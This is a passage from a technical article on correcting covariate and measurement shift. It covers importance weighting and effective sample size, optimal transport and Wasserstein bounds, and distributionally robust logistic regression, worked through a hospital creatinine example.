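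All of these methods estimate the weights first and then fit the outcome model. In *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer combined the two steps in a single optimisation that fits the source-or-target classifier and the outcome classifier together. The optimisation problem is convex under certain conditions, and they tested the method on spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection. Feng and Tian consider the two-step version easier to use.

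### The cost in effective sample size

Weighting makes a few records count heavily, and the result then depends on the chance outcomes of those few. The effective sample size measures this loss:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single record has all the weight. In the example with young and old patients, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 7,350. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that n_eff/n approaches 1/E_S[r(x)²] in large samples if this average is finite.

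For a translated Gaussian the answer is explicit. Let the source inputs be independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the target be the same distribution moved by δ, with P(y|x) fixed. Dividing one density by the other gives

r(x) = exp(δ·x − ‖δ‖²/2)

The average of exp(2δ·x) over the source is exp(2‖δ‖²), so E_S[r(x)²] = exp(2‖δ‖² − ‖δ‖²) = exp(‖δ‖²), and

n_eff ≈ n · exp(−‖δ‖²)

| Features, each moved by 0.2 standard deviations | ‖δ‖ | Effective size of 10,000 records |
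|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 9,608 |
| 25 | 1 | 3,679 |
| 100 | 2 | 183 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 3 |

In the third row, no single feature has moved far, but the target lies 2 standard deviations from the source in the direction of δ, and about 228 of the 10,000 records carry half the total weight.

The effective sample size calculated from the data will often be too high. With ‖δ‖ = 2, half of E_S[r(x)²] comes from inputs more than 4 standard deviations out along δ, and about 73% of samples of 10,000 contain no such inputs. The sum of squared weights is then too small, so the formula gives an effective sample size well above 183.

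The loss depends on the length of δ, not its direction, whereas a fixed logistic classifier's predictions changed only with the component of δ along its weights. A shift in features unrelated to the outcome therefore doesn't harm a correct classifier, but it can still ruin a weighted refit. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features never raises the limiting effective sample size, and they recommend selecting features before weighting. This selection needs care because dropping age from hospital A's model, for example, would raise the effective sample size but also make P(y|x) differ between the hospitals.

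*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies a safer reduction, in which the weights depend only on a summary of the inputs that keeps all their information about the label. It proves that, under further conditions and with a large enough sample, these weights give a lower expected target loss than weights based on all the inputs. The summary must also be learned from data, so some of this gain may be lost in practice.

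These calculations treat r(x) as known. When it is estimated, the fitted model also varies with the sample of target inputs, and *High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) derives a separate variance term for this. Much of the theory also assumes that r(x) has an upper bound, which it lacks for a translated Gaussian. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) attempts to cover that case.

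### Clipping and flattening

Clipping and flattening are two simple ways to make the weights less extreme. Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no weighting and 1 means full weighting. Both only partly adjust the source sample, so a misspecified model is fitted to a population somewhere between A's and B's.

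This is literally true of flattening when the target is a translated Gaussian. The weights r(x)^λ turn the source into a Gaussian centred on λδ, and the effective sample size becomes n · exp(−λ²‖δ‖²). To illustrate the bias, suppose a single feature moves by 2 standard deviations and we fit a straight line where the true curve is x². The last column below gives the extra mean squared error on the target from fitting the line to the wrong population, beyond the error of 2 that the best line leaves.

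| Weights | Weighted mean of x | Effective size of 10,000 records | Extra squared error from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 0 | 10,000 | 32 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 3,679 | 5 |
| Clipped at 10 | 1.56 | 1,540 | 2.0 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.75 | 1.5 | 1,054 | 1.1 |
| Full (λ = 1) | 2 | 183 | 0 |

Going halfway removes most of the bias and keeps more than a third of the effective sample. The best λ depends on the noise in the outcomes, the number of records and how wrong the model is, which is usually unknown. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a form of cross-validation that also weights the held-out records, because ordinary cross-validation measures performance on the source.

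Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear regression for each of a range of λ values and average the fits instead of choosing a single λ. They set each fit's share of the average to minimise an estimate of the target error. In their simulations, a linear model with six features approximated a function with cubic and interaction terms, using 50 to 200 source records. The unweighted regression did well when the outcomes were noisy and the records few. As the noise fell, bias mattered more and stronger weighting did relatively better.

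They then predicted birth weight from American birth certificates, with 2016 as the source and 2024 as the target. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size. With 50 source records, its mean squared error was on average 0.0142 kg² higher than that of the best method in each run. The difference was 0.0112 for the unweighted fit and 0.0103 for the average over λ. Clipping the weights at their 90th percentile made almost no difference. These gaps are small, and the relation between the inputs and birth weight may have changed in eight years, so the experiment gives only modest support for caution with full weights.

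### How many records an estimate needs

Adil and Błasiok asked how much data it takes to estimate the average of an unknown function over the target distribution, given the function's values on source records and a set of unlabelled target inputs. The function could record whether a fixed classifier is wrong about each input, if the input determines the label. They assume only that the function's values lie between −1 and 1, but they also place conditions on the two distributions. For two Gaussians that are close to each other, estimating the average to within ε takes on the order of d²/ε² records from each distribution, where d is the number of features. If the Gaussians have the same spread in every direction, on the order of d/ε² is enough.

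Their method for Gaussians estimates the two densities separately and divides one by the other, which most authors advise against. For a wider class of distributions, they prove that this works if the ratio is rarely large on the target and the algorithm discards source records whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold B. The source density must then be accurate to about ε/B, and the algorithm needs on the order of B²/ε² labelled records. Discarding records adds bias of at most order ε, because the function is bounded and little of the target distribution lies in the discarded region.

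They also give what they describe as the first theoretical guarantee for weights from logistic regression. It covers distributions in the same exponential family, such as the Gaussian or Poisson family. It requires on the order of B⁴D/ε⁸ records, where D is the number of parameters and B now limits the distance between the distributions. For ε = 0.05, the factor 1/ε⁸ alone is about 26 billion. This is an upper bound, and the logistic method presumably needs far fewer records in practice, but the theory doesn't yet explain why.

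The theory of kernel mean matching has a similar gap. The standard bound assumes that the function belongs to the class the kernel defines. Adil and Błasiok show that a cruder method, which learns the function from the source and averages its predictions over the target inputs, achieves the same order of error with the same amount of data. So this bound is no reason to prefer the weights, even though users report good results with them.

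### When weighting helps

Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* shows that the best weights depend on whether the model is correctly specified. The density ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model is misspecified, while equal weights are best if the model is correct. For moderate samples the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira proposed an information criterion to select it.

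Ge and colleagues strengthened the case for equal weights with an optimality result that covers every kind of method, whereas Shimodaira had compared ordinary maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. They also found a bound for the weighted version, proportional to Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹)/n. Here H_w measures how sharply the target loss curves around its minimum, and G_w is the average of the squared weight times the outer product of the loss gradient with itself. For a correct model, this trace is at least as large as the Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) of the unweighted fit.

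Weighting can greatly increase estimation error. In a correctly specified linear regression with 100 standard normal features, 10,000 records and a translation of length 2, the trace for the unweighted fit is 100 + 2² = 104. Estimation error therefore adds about 1% of the noise variance to the squared error on the target. For weighted least squares, the large-sample formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a trace of about 5,590, which raises the added error to 56% of the noise variance. This is close to the error expected from fitting 100 coefficients to 183 records.

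Weighting can, however, remove the kind of bias shown in the table above. When a line is fitted to x², the unweighted fit has an extra error of 32 that more source data cannot reduce, but full weighting eliminates it. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighting is still narrower than the one for maximum likelihood. It requires a bounded density ratio, and their proof that weighting is the best possible method covers only specially constructed examples.

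The theorems are consistent with each other, but researchers disagree about which case real models fall into. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models can express almost any relation and are therefore close to correct. Sugiyama and colleagues answered an earlier version of this argument in 2008. They argued that a model complex enough to be correct may have a huge variance, so analysts have to choose a suitable complexity, and ordinary cross-validation is biased under covariate shift. Analysts therefore need weights to choose the model, even if they don't need them to fit it.

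This is a good reply, but weighting reduces the effective sample size in cross-validation just as it does in training. With an effective sample of 183, weighted cross-validation can distinguish a very bad model from a good one but can do little more. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (2025) finds a similar division for regressions that select from many features. A weighted criterion reaches the optimal rate when the model is misspecified, and a standard one is enough when the full model is correct and the shift is moderate.

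Source data alone cannot show whether a model is correct enough, because a line may fit well over the source's range but extrapolate badly. Weighting is most useful when the model is simple, the shift is moderate and the effective sample size remains large. When many features are translated far, the unweighted fit may be better even if the model is somewhat wrong.

### Flexible and overparameterised models

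Weights can still matter when the model is flexible. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from a straight line to a very flexible curve, depending on the kernel. As the data grow, the fitted function approaches the function in the kernel's class that is closest to the truth, measured on the source distribution without weights and on the target distribution with density-ratio weights. If the class contains the true function, both fits converge to it. But even a flexible class may not contain it, for instance when all the functions in the class are smooth and the true one has a jump.

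The paper also shows that clipped weights can give faster convergence than the exact ratio if the limit is well chosen. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where a limit of 10 multiplied the effective sample size by more than eight.

Weighting may have little lasting effect on neural networks with more parameters than training records. Gogolashvili and colleagues discuss a 2019 experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weights affected a deep classifier early in training but lost their influence once the network had separated the positive from the negative examples. A likely reason is that such a network can push the loss of every record towards zero at once, whereas weights matter when fitting some records better means fitting others worse. Later theoretical work by Xu and colleagues (2021) helped to explain the finding, but its bound on the error of weighted networks suggests some benefit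 from weighting.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) notes that weights for images are hard to define because a density ratio over all pixels is practically out of reach. The experimenters therefore merged cats and dogs into one class, "animal", and cars and trucks into another, "vehicle". Changing the share of cats among the animals then shifts the input distribution without changing any image's label. Hospitals could do something similar with recorded groups, such as age bands or referral routes, if those groups capture what has changed.

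In the UK Biobank experiment, gradient boosting presumably approximated the true relationship well enough that the loss of effective sample size from weighting outweighed any reduction in bias.

### Why weighting cannot repair a measurement shift

Suppose that B's patients are just like A's but its analyser reads 0.3 mg/dL high. The first line of the identity still holds, but the second fraction no longer cancels. The correct weight for a record is

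r(x) · P'(y|x)/P(y|x)

which depends on the label as well as the input. Unlabelled readings from B can only supply r(x).

Weighting makes readings of 1.8 more common in A's data, but patients at A with that reading still die at a rate of 19.8%. If A's model is correctly specified and there are enough records, refitting therefore gives the same model, which predicts a 19.8% risk for a patient at B whose true risk is 11.9%. A misspecified model would change to fit A's relation between reading and risk more closely at higher readings, but that relation is different at B.

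A weighted test on A's data would miss the problem too. It would show a well-calibrated model and predict more deaths at B than at A, even though the two hospitals have the same death rate.

Subtracting the offset from B's readings uses all of A's records at full weight. In the example with 100 features, weighting would reduce 10,000 records to an effective sample size of 183 and leave every logit wrong by w·δ. If B has both a miscalibrated analyser and older patients, it must subtract the offset before estimating the density ratio, because a ratio estimated from the raw readings would include the analyser's error as if it were a difference between patients.

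## Theory: describing a shift by optimal transport

Subtracting an offset corrects a measurement shift, but hospital B must first find the offset. If nobody has run the same blood samples through both analysers, B may have only its own unlabelled readings and A's records. Optimal transport needs only these data. It finds the way to turn A's distribution into B's that moves the readings as little as possible, which gives both a distance between the distributions and a guess at which value in B's distribution each of A's readings corresponds to.

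### Plans, maps and distances

A transport plan specifies how much mass goes from each source input x to each target input x'. The amounts leaving x must add up to the source mass at x, and the amounts arriving at x' must add up to the target mass at x'. A transport map is more restrictive, because it sends all the mass at x to a single point, T(x). Redko, Flamary and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Transport for Multi-source Domain Adaptation under Target Shift*, trace the problem with maps to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and the relaxed version, which allows plans, to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942.

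The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the average distance that the mass travels under the cheapest plan. W₂ uses squared distances and takes the square root at the end:

W₁ = min over plans of the average of ‖x − x'‖

W₂ = min over plans of √(average of ‖x − x'‖²)

Suppose half of A's patients have a creatinine reading of 1.0 and half have 1.5, while a quarter of B's have 1.0 and three quarters have 2.0. Let p be the share of the total mass that stays at 1.0. The constraints then fix everything else: 0.5 − p goes from 1.0 to 2.0, 0.25 − p goes from 1.5 to 1.0, and 0.25 + p goes from 1.5 to 2.0. The average distance is 0.75 − p, so p should be as large as possible. B has a mass of only 0.25 at 1.0, which gives this plan:

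| Reading at A | Share sent to 1.0 | Share sent to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 50% |

W₁ is therefore 0.5. The same plan minimises the average squared distance, which is 0.375, so W₂ is about 0.61. No map can reproduce this plan, because it splits the patients at 1.0 between two destinations.

For larger samples, the problem is a linear program with one unknown for each pair of records. With a single input, a shortcut is to match the lowest readings at A with the lowest at B and continue upwards.

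### The distance of a translation

Translating a distribution by δ moves it a Wasserstein distance of exactly ‖δ‖. The distance is at most ‖δ‖ because one possible transport plan moves every input by δ. It is at least ‖δ‖ because the average displacement under any plan equals the difference between the two means, which is δ, and the average length of a set of displacements is at least the length of their average. The argument works for W₁ and W₂ and for distributions of any shape. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) uses translated Gaussians in 70 dimensions to check an estimate of W₁, because their true distance is known.

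For two Gaussians with means m and m' and covariance matrices Σ and Σ', Sad Saoud, Ngolè Mboula and Gouy-Pailler (2026), in *Learning Transferable Representations Across Distributional Shifts via Koopman Operator and Optimal Transport*, give the standard formula

W₂² = ‖m − m'‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ' − 2(Σ^½ Σ' Σ^½)^½)

With one input this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If A's readings have mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.3, and B's have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.4, then W₂ = √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. The optimal map is

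T(x) = 1.5 + (0.4/0.3)(x − 1.2)

This map has the form ψ + θx that Luijken and colleagues use for a second measurement of the same quantity, so under ideal conditions transport recovers both a scale factor and an offset. But if B's extra spread comes from random noise in its analyser, the map still stretches the readings and moves the extreme ones too far.

Many other measures of difference become infinite or stop changing when two distributions do not overlap. In the earlier example, with A's readings spread evenly between 0 and 1 and B's 0.3 higher, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of B from A is infinite because some of B's readings fall where A has none. The total variation distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the offset is 1 and stays there for any larger offset. The Wasserstein distance equals the size of the offset. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Minimum Wasserstein distance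 estimator under covariate shift* that the other measures have this problem with almost any two samples of continuous data, because the samples share no exact values.

The drawback is that the distance depends on the units. Recording creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL multiplies an offset by about 88. With several inputs, the choice of scales affects which movements count as short.

### From distance to loss

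Suppose a function f changes by at most L for each unit of distance, so that L is its Lipschitz constant. Any plan pairs source points with target points, and the difference between the two averages of f is the average of f(x') − f(x) over these pairs. That is at most L times the average distance. Choosing the cheapest plan gives

|average of f on the target − average of f on the source| ≤ L · W₁

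*Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives this short proof. Kantorovich and Rubinstein showed in 1958 that W₁ is also the largest difference in mean that any function with L = 1 can produce, which is why the inequality is called a duality bound. In the example above, f(x) = x reaches this maximum, since the mean reading is 1.25 at A and 1.75 at B.

If f is a model's loss, the inequality limits how much the average loss can change. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) uses it this way, with W₁ measured between whole records rather than inputs alone. The inequality also motivates training a model for the worst distribution within a given distance of the source.

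A distance between unlabelled inputs cannot bound the change in loss without an assumption about labels. Suppose that A's readings are symmetric around their mean, and that a fault at B reflects every reading about that mean. The distribution of readings is unchanged, so W₁ is 0, but the sickest patients now get the lowest predicted risks.

Under measurement shift, the right plan pairs only records that share a label. The derivative of the log-loss with respect to the logit is p − y, which is at most 1 in absolute value, so L is at most ‖w‖. At hospital B, where the weight is 2 and the offset is 0.3, the average log-loss can therefore rise by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

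Under strict covariate shift, f is the expected log-loss at x over the possible labels. Its slope depends on both the model and how steeply the true risk changes. If the model is correct, the slope in the logit η is −ηp(1 − p), which is at most 0.224 in magnitude, so L is at most 0.224‖w‖.

When neither assumption holds, the bound needs a second term. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) derives a bound with one term for how far the inputs move and another for how much P(y|x) changes, each multiplied by its own Lipschitz factor.

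### A tighter bound for logistic classifiers

Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, study shifts that change some features of an input and leave its label and its other features alone, such as a new background behind a photographed bird. Let ρ limit the root-mean-square displacement in any one direction, and let a be ρ times the length of the weights on the features that change. Then

increase in average log-loss ≤ min{a, aB + a²/8}

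B is the root mean square, over the source, of the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. The first term in the sum comes from the slope of the log-loss, which equals that probability for each record. The second term comes from the curvature of the log-loss.

For a classifier that minimises the average log-loss on the source distribution, Bai and colleagues prove that *B* is at most ½. The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum, slightly rescaling all the weights leaves the loss unchanged to first order. For an arbitrary classifier, the coefficient on *a* in the bound cannot be below 1, because when a classifier is already confidently wrong about a record, each further unit of logit in the wrong direction adds almost a full unit of log-loss.

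At hospital B, a is 0.6, and for patients whose true risk is 11.9%, B is 0.32.

| Shift of 0.3 mg/dL at hospital B | Bound on the rise in log-loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement shift, general duality bound | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Measurement shift, bound of Bai and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.022 |
| Measurement shift, same offset for everyone | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Strict covariate shift, correct model | 0.134 | 0.132 |

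The first two bounds allow for displacements that differ between patients. In the worst case, survivors' readings shift up and those of patients who die shift down. A faulty analyser's errors don't depend on who will die, so they largely cancel in the average, which leaves the earlier bound of (w·δ)²/8.

The general bound also assumes the worst-case direction. In the earlier example with 100 features, the weight vector has length 4, so the bound is 4 for any translation of length 1, but a translation in a random direction would typically change the logit by only 0.4. Measuring the distance between the two distributions of logits instead of inputs avoids this problem.

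For a neural network, even L is hard to obtain. *TRACE* (2026) replaces it with a quantile of the gradient norms on held-out examples, and W₁ with a quantity that is faster to compute. These substitutions make the bound practical, but it becomes an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Adapting a classifier by transport

The usual procedure moves the source records to where the target records are and trains a new classifier there:

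1. Give each labelled source record an equal share of the mass, and do the same for the unlabelled target records.
2. Calculate the squared distance between every source record and every target record.
3. Find the cheapest plan.
4. Move each source record to the average position of the target records that receive its mass, weighted by how much each receives. This is called barycentric mapping.
5. Let every record keep its label, and train a classifier on the moved records.

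Other methods avoid retraining. MIT's lecture notes describe one that keeps the source classifier and predicts for a target input by averaging the classifier's predictions over the source inputs that the transport plan matches with it. Redko and colleagues use label propagation, which gives each target record a mix of source labels, weighted by how much of the record's mass comes from each label.

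According to Chow, moving labelled records assumes that a single map φ, shared by both classes, gives the moved source records (φ(x), y) the same joint distribution as the target records. P(y|x) can then change, but the class proportions cannot. φ must also be the optimal transport map. Chow credits Courty and colleagues (2017) with a proof that transport recovers φ when it is affine. The result needs restrictions because, for example, a half-turn of a symmetric cloud of points leaves the cloud unchanged, so the optimal plan moves nothing instead of recovering the rotation.

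These assumptions suit a measurement shift. If B's analyser reads 0.3 too high and its patients are like A's, the optimal plan moves a reading of 1.5 to 1.8 and keeps its 11.9% risk, which is correct. If B's patients are actually sicker, the plan is the same but the true risk at 1.8 is 19.8%. So transport with labels attached fails under strict covariate shift, just as re-weighting fails under measurement shift. Papers often don't separate the two cases. Sad Saoud and colleagues, for instance, introduce transport for the case in which P(y|x) stays the same.

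Barycentric mapping also has a practical limit, because the plan covers only the records used to compute it. Mapping a new source record requires solving the problem again, whereas a formula such as the Gaussian map can be applied to it directly.

### When class proportions differ

Suppose half of the source records are negative but only 20% of the target records are. The plan must send all of the source's negative mass to the target, where the negatives can take at most 20% of the total mass. Therefore at least 30% of the total mass, which is 60% of the source negatives, must go to target positives. This follows from the constraints on the plan, so it holds however well separated the classes are.

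The new classifier is then trained on moved records, some of which have the wrong label. In the best case, the target positives receive 50% of the total mass from source positives and 30% from source negatives, so 37.5% (30/80) of their labels are wrong.

The simplest transport correction, which subtracts the difference between the two means, fails in the same way. In the example with 100 features and class means of 0.2 and −0.2, suppose the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%. The overall mean of every feature then rises by 0.12, although no instrument has changed. Subtracting 0.12 from each feature lowers every logit by 4.8 and reduces accuracy on the target from 97.7% to 83.0%.

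Redko and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with a target that was 20% one class and 80% the other. They also tested it on satellite images of Zurich, where the task was to label patches as road, building, tree or grass, and the class proportions varied between images. The table shows accuracy with five simulated sources, which were balanced on average, and with 17 source images. "Joint estimation" is their method, which estimates the target's class proportions together with the transport plan.

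| Method | Simulated data | Zurich images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80% | 63% |
| Plain transport, moved records | 63% | 50% |
| Plain transport, label propagation | 74% | 59% |
| Joint estimation, moved records | 81% | 60% |
| Joint estimation, label propagation | 88% | 73% |

Plain transport did worse than no adaptation in both cases. The simulated results are averages over only five runs and vary a good deal. With other numbers of sources, the accuracy of plain transport with moved records ranged from 53% to 77%, but it was always lower than the accuracy without adaptation.

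Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer*, describe the same failure for a class that is rare in the source. Such a class has too little mass to cover all its members in the target, so the rest get their labels from other classes. They found that these labels came from the classes with the most spare mass, not the classes most similar to the rare one. The resulting errors look confident, so they are hard to detect from the plan itself.

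### Estimating the proportions, relaxing the plan, changing the cost

Joint estimation weights the source classes to minimize the Wasserstein distance between the source and the target. Redko and colleagues prove that the true target proportions are the unique solution if no class is a mixture of the others. *OT Score* (2025) reports a similar test with two clusters, which held 20% and 80% of the source records but equal shares of the target records. The transport cost was lowest at the correct re-weighting.

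The proof assumes label shift. If an instrument has also moved the inputs within each class, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose the negatives all sit at −1 and the positives at 1. If B's instrument adds more than 1 to every value, B's negatives are closer to A's positives than to A's negatives, and the weights that minimize transport put all of B's patients in the positive class. For smaller offsets, the method still finds the right proportions in this example, and a transport plan with those proportions then recovers the offset.

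Unbalanced transport replaces the strict constraints on mass with penalties, so some source records can send less than their full share. *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) applies it where the target lacks some of the source's classes, and learns a plan between classes as well as one between records. Khodabandeh Yalabadi and colleagues found that relaxing the constraints recovered only a limited part of the lost accuracy, whereas matching the source's class weights to the target's composition helped substantially. A likely reason is that a relaxed plan drops mass with a high transport cost, which may not belong to the surplus class.

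The third remedy changes the cost of movement. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, use a few known pairs, each consisting of a source record and its true counterpart in the target. They average the outer products of the displacements to get a matrix Σ and replace the ordinary distance with

d(x, x') = √((x − x')ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − x'))

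where a larger η gives the known pairs more influence. Movement in the directions of the known displacements becomes cheap, while movement at right angles to them costs as much as before. If the pairs are blood samples that went through both analysers, they differ in creatinine but not in the patient's age. The plan then has less reason to match a 50-year-old at A with a 70-year-old at B who happens to have a similar reading.

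In one test, the source was a set of hourly air-quality records and the target was the same days one hour later, so the true pairs were known. Using five of these pairs reduced the average error in the predicted positions from 0.44 to 0.20. A single pair reduced it from 0.45 to 0.34, while five pairs with scrambled partners reduced it only to about 0.35. In a harder test, the target was two interlocking crescents of points rotated by 90 degrees, and a nonlinear version with 40 known pairs reduced the error from 1.33 to 0.10.

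The new cost prevents the plan from matching points across classes just because the classes lie close together. It does not change which plans are allowed, so when the share of negatives falls from 50% to 20%, every plan still sends at least 60% of the source negatives to target positives. The crescent experiment did not test this because its classes were equal in size. The method is also unnecessary for a plain offset, since a hospital with matched blood samples can estimate the offset by averaging the differences between them.

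### Transport without moving the labels

Optimal transport can also be used for strict covariate shift if the source records stay where they are and only their weights change. Lang and colleagues choose the weights that minimise W₂ between the weighted source records and the target records. Because the source weights are not fixed in advance, the optimal plan matches each target record with its nearest source record, and each source record's weight is the share of target records matched to it.

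Suppose A has patients with readings of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, of whom only the last died, and B has patients with readings of 1.1, 1.6, 1.7 and 1.9. Matching each patient at B to the nearest one at A gives the A patients weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, so the estimated death rate at B is 25%. This is the old method of filling in each missing outcome from the nearest neighbour. Multiplying the weights by the number of source records gives estimates of the density ratio without modelling the densities or their ratio.

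In simulations with two inputs and six different relations between input and outcome, the estimator and a version that adds a regression model had lower errors than importance weighting in nearly every setting. When the relation was simple, such as a straight line, weights based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence sometimes did slightly better. On rainfall records from Bangladesh with artificially deleted values, the mean squared error was 2.66, compared with 3.07 to 3.17 for the standard methods. This advantage is uncertain because the squared errors had a standard deviation of about 3.8 over 100 repetitions.

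Lang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate is as precise in large samples as if the target outcomes had been available. They conclude that it can beat the usual limit on efficiency, which seems too optimistic. One source record is often the nearest neighbour of several target records, so its random error is repeated in all of them. With one input, equally large samples and no shift, this reuse makes outcome noise contribute about 2.5 times as much variance as fresh outcomes would. For the same reason, the effective sample size of these weights is only about 40% of the number of records, even without a shift. The simulation that checked the theorem used outcomes with little noise, where the extra variance would be hard to see.

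The conditions are also hard to verify. The paper confirms them for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For d inputs, it cites an earlier result by Portier and colleagues (2024) on the same estimator, in which the error includes a term of order n^(−1/d) for n source records. With 10,000 records, n^(−1/d) is 0.0001 for one input and 0.40 for ten, because nearest neighbours are farther apart when there are more inputs.

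### Computation and high dimensions

Solving for the exact plan with n records on each side takes time of order n³ log n. Entropic regularisation makes this faster by adding a penalty equal to ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the plan and one that ignores distance. Sinkhorn's algorithm then solves the regularised problem by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix until the row and column totals are right. Each round takes time of order n².

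The penalty blurs the plan. As ε approaches 0 the solution approaches an exact optimal plan, and as ε grows each source record spreads its mass over all the target records. Barycentric mapping then pulls every record towards the target's mean. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 that differ only by an offset, the effect is easy to calculate:

| ε | Spread of the moved records (true value 1) |
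|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.19 |

The average offset is right in every row, but a classifier trained on the moved records in the last row would get almost identical inputs for every patient. In the air-quality test of Naumann and colleagues, entropic transport with ε = 0.05 had an error of 1.08, against 0.44 for the exact plan. Some blurring can still help. Entropic transport was a strong competitor in their classification test with the crescents, because averaging over many partners smoothed out the mistaken matches between classes.

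Wasserstein distances are hard to estimate from samples when there are many inputs. This is the main statistical difficulty, and regularisation does not remove it. With d > 2 inputs and n records, the error of the estimated W₁ shrinks in general only like n^(−1/d), so halving it with ten inputs takes about 1,000 times as many records. The entropic version with a fixed ε can converge faster, but to a different quantity.

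Suppose two hospitals each draw 10,000 records from the same distribution of 100 independent standard normal features. The true W₂ distance is 0, but a typical record's nearest neighbour in the other sample is about 11 units away, so the estimated W₂ is at least about 11. Translating one sample by a distance of 2, which was enough to ruin a weighted refit, would raise the estimate by less than 0.2.

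The difference between the two sample means estimates the same translation with a typical error of only 0.14. If B has good reason to expect a plain offset and the same mix of patients as A, it does better to use this estimate than to compute a full plan.

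## Experiments with imposed shifts, and training for the worst case

The corrections described so far all need data from hospital B. If hospital A releases its model to hospitals it has never seen, it has no target readings to weight towards and no offset to subtract, but it can prepare for a range of possible shifts. Distributionally robust training chooses the classifier with the lowest loss under the worst distribution in a set around the training data. Researchers test such classifiers by imposing shifts on data whose labels they know.

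### From the worst case to a penalty on the weights

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, applied this idea to the logistic classifier. Their set is the ball of distributions whose Wasserstein distance W₁ from the training records is at most ε. The underlying distance between two records with inputs x and x' is ‖x − x'‖, plus κ if their labels differ. Training minimises the highest average log-loss over all distributions in the ball.

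If κ is infinite, every record keeps its label, and this highest average log-loss is exactly

average log-loss on the training records + ε‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of the weights, which is the largest change in the logit that a movement of length 1 can cause. With Euclidean distance, it is the ordinary length of w. If the length of a movement is instead the largest change in any one feature, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights, and the formula becomes the lasso, a standard method that sets many weights to zero. Statisticians already used such penalties to reduce overfitting. Here the strength of the penalty can also be interpreted, because it equals the radius of the ball.

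In the proof, an adversary moves records to raise their log-loss and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of distance. Moving a record toward the wrong class raises its log-loss by less than ‖w‖* per unit, but the rate approaches ‖w‖* as the record becomes more badly misclassified. No move is therefore worthwhile if λ is at least ‖w‖*, but if λ is lower, the adversary can gain without limit by moving a record farther and farther. The critical penalty is ‖w‖*, so the worst-case increase in log-loss for a budget of ε is ε‖w‖*.

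A finite κ adds a term for label changes. If the model classified a record correctly, flipping its label raises its log-loss by exactly the size of its logit, so the extra term applies to the records the model is most confident about.

An infinite κ is better understood as a model of measurement shift. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret it as a belief that the label is an exact function of the input, but that is too strict. A survivor's reading of 1.4 and a reading of 1.6 from a patient who died can both move to 1.5 without changing either label, so the ball includes distributions in which the same reading occurs with both outcomes.

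### A common translation is far from the worst case

Suppose the weights have length 2 and ε is 0.1, so the penalty is 0.2. A single translation of length 0.1 changes every logit by at most 0.2. It raises the average log-loss of a classifier with a fitted intercept by at most 0.005, by the earlier bound (w·δ)²/8, which is one fortieth of the penalty.

The ball allows much more than a common translation. The table gives examples for patients at hospital A with a creatinine reading of 1.5 mg/dL, of whom 11.9% die. The weight on creatinine is 2, and each movement has an average distance of 0.1 mg/dL.

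| Movement | Rise in average log-loss |
|---|---|
| All readings rise by 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Survivors' readings rise by 0.1, the others' fall by 0.1 | 0.044 |
| Readings of 1% of patients, all survivors, rise by 10 | 0.179 |
| Readings of 0.1% of patients, all survivors, rise by 100 | 0.198 |

In the second row each class moves towards the other, so the errors no longer cancel. The last two rows come closest to the limit of 0.2 by leaving nearly all patients' readings unchanged and moving a few to absurd values, which no miscalibrated analyser does.

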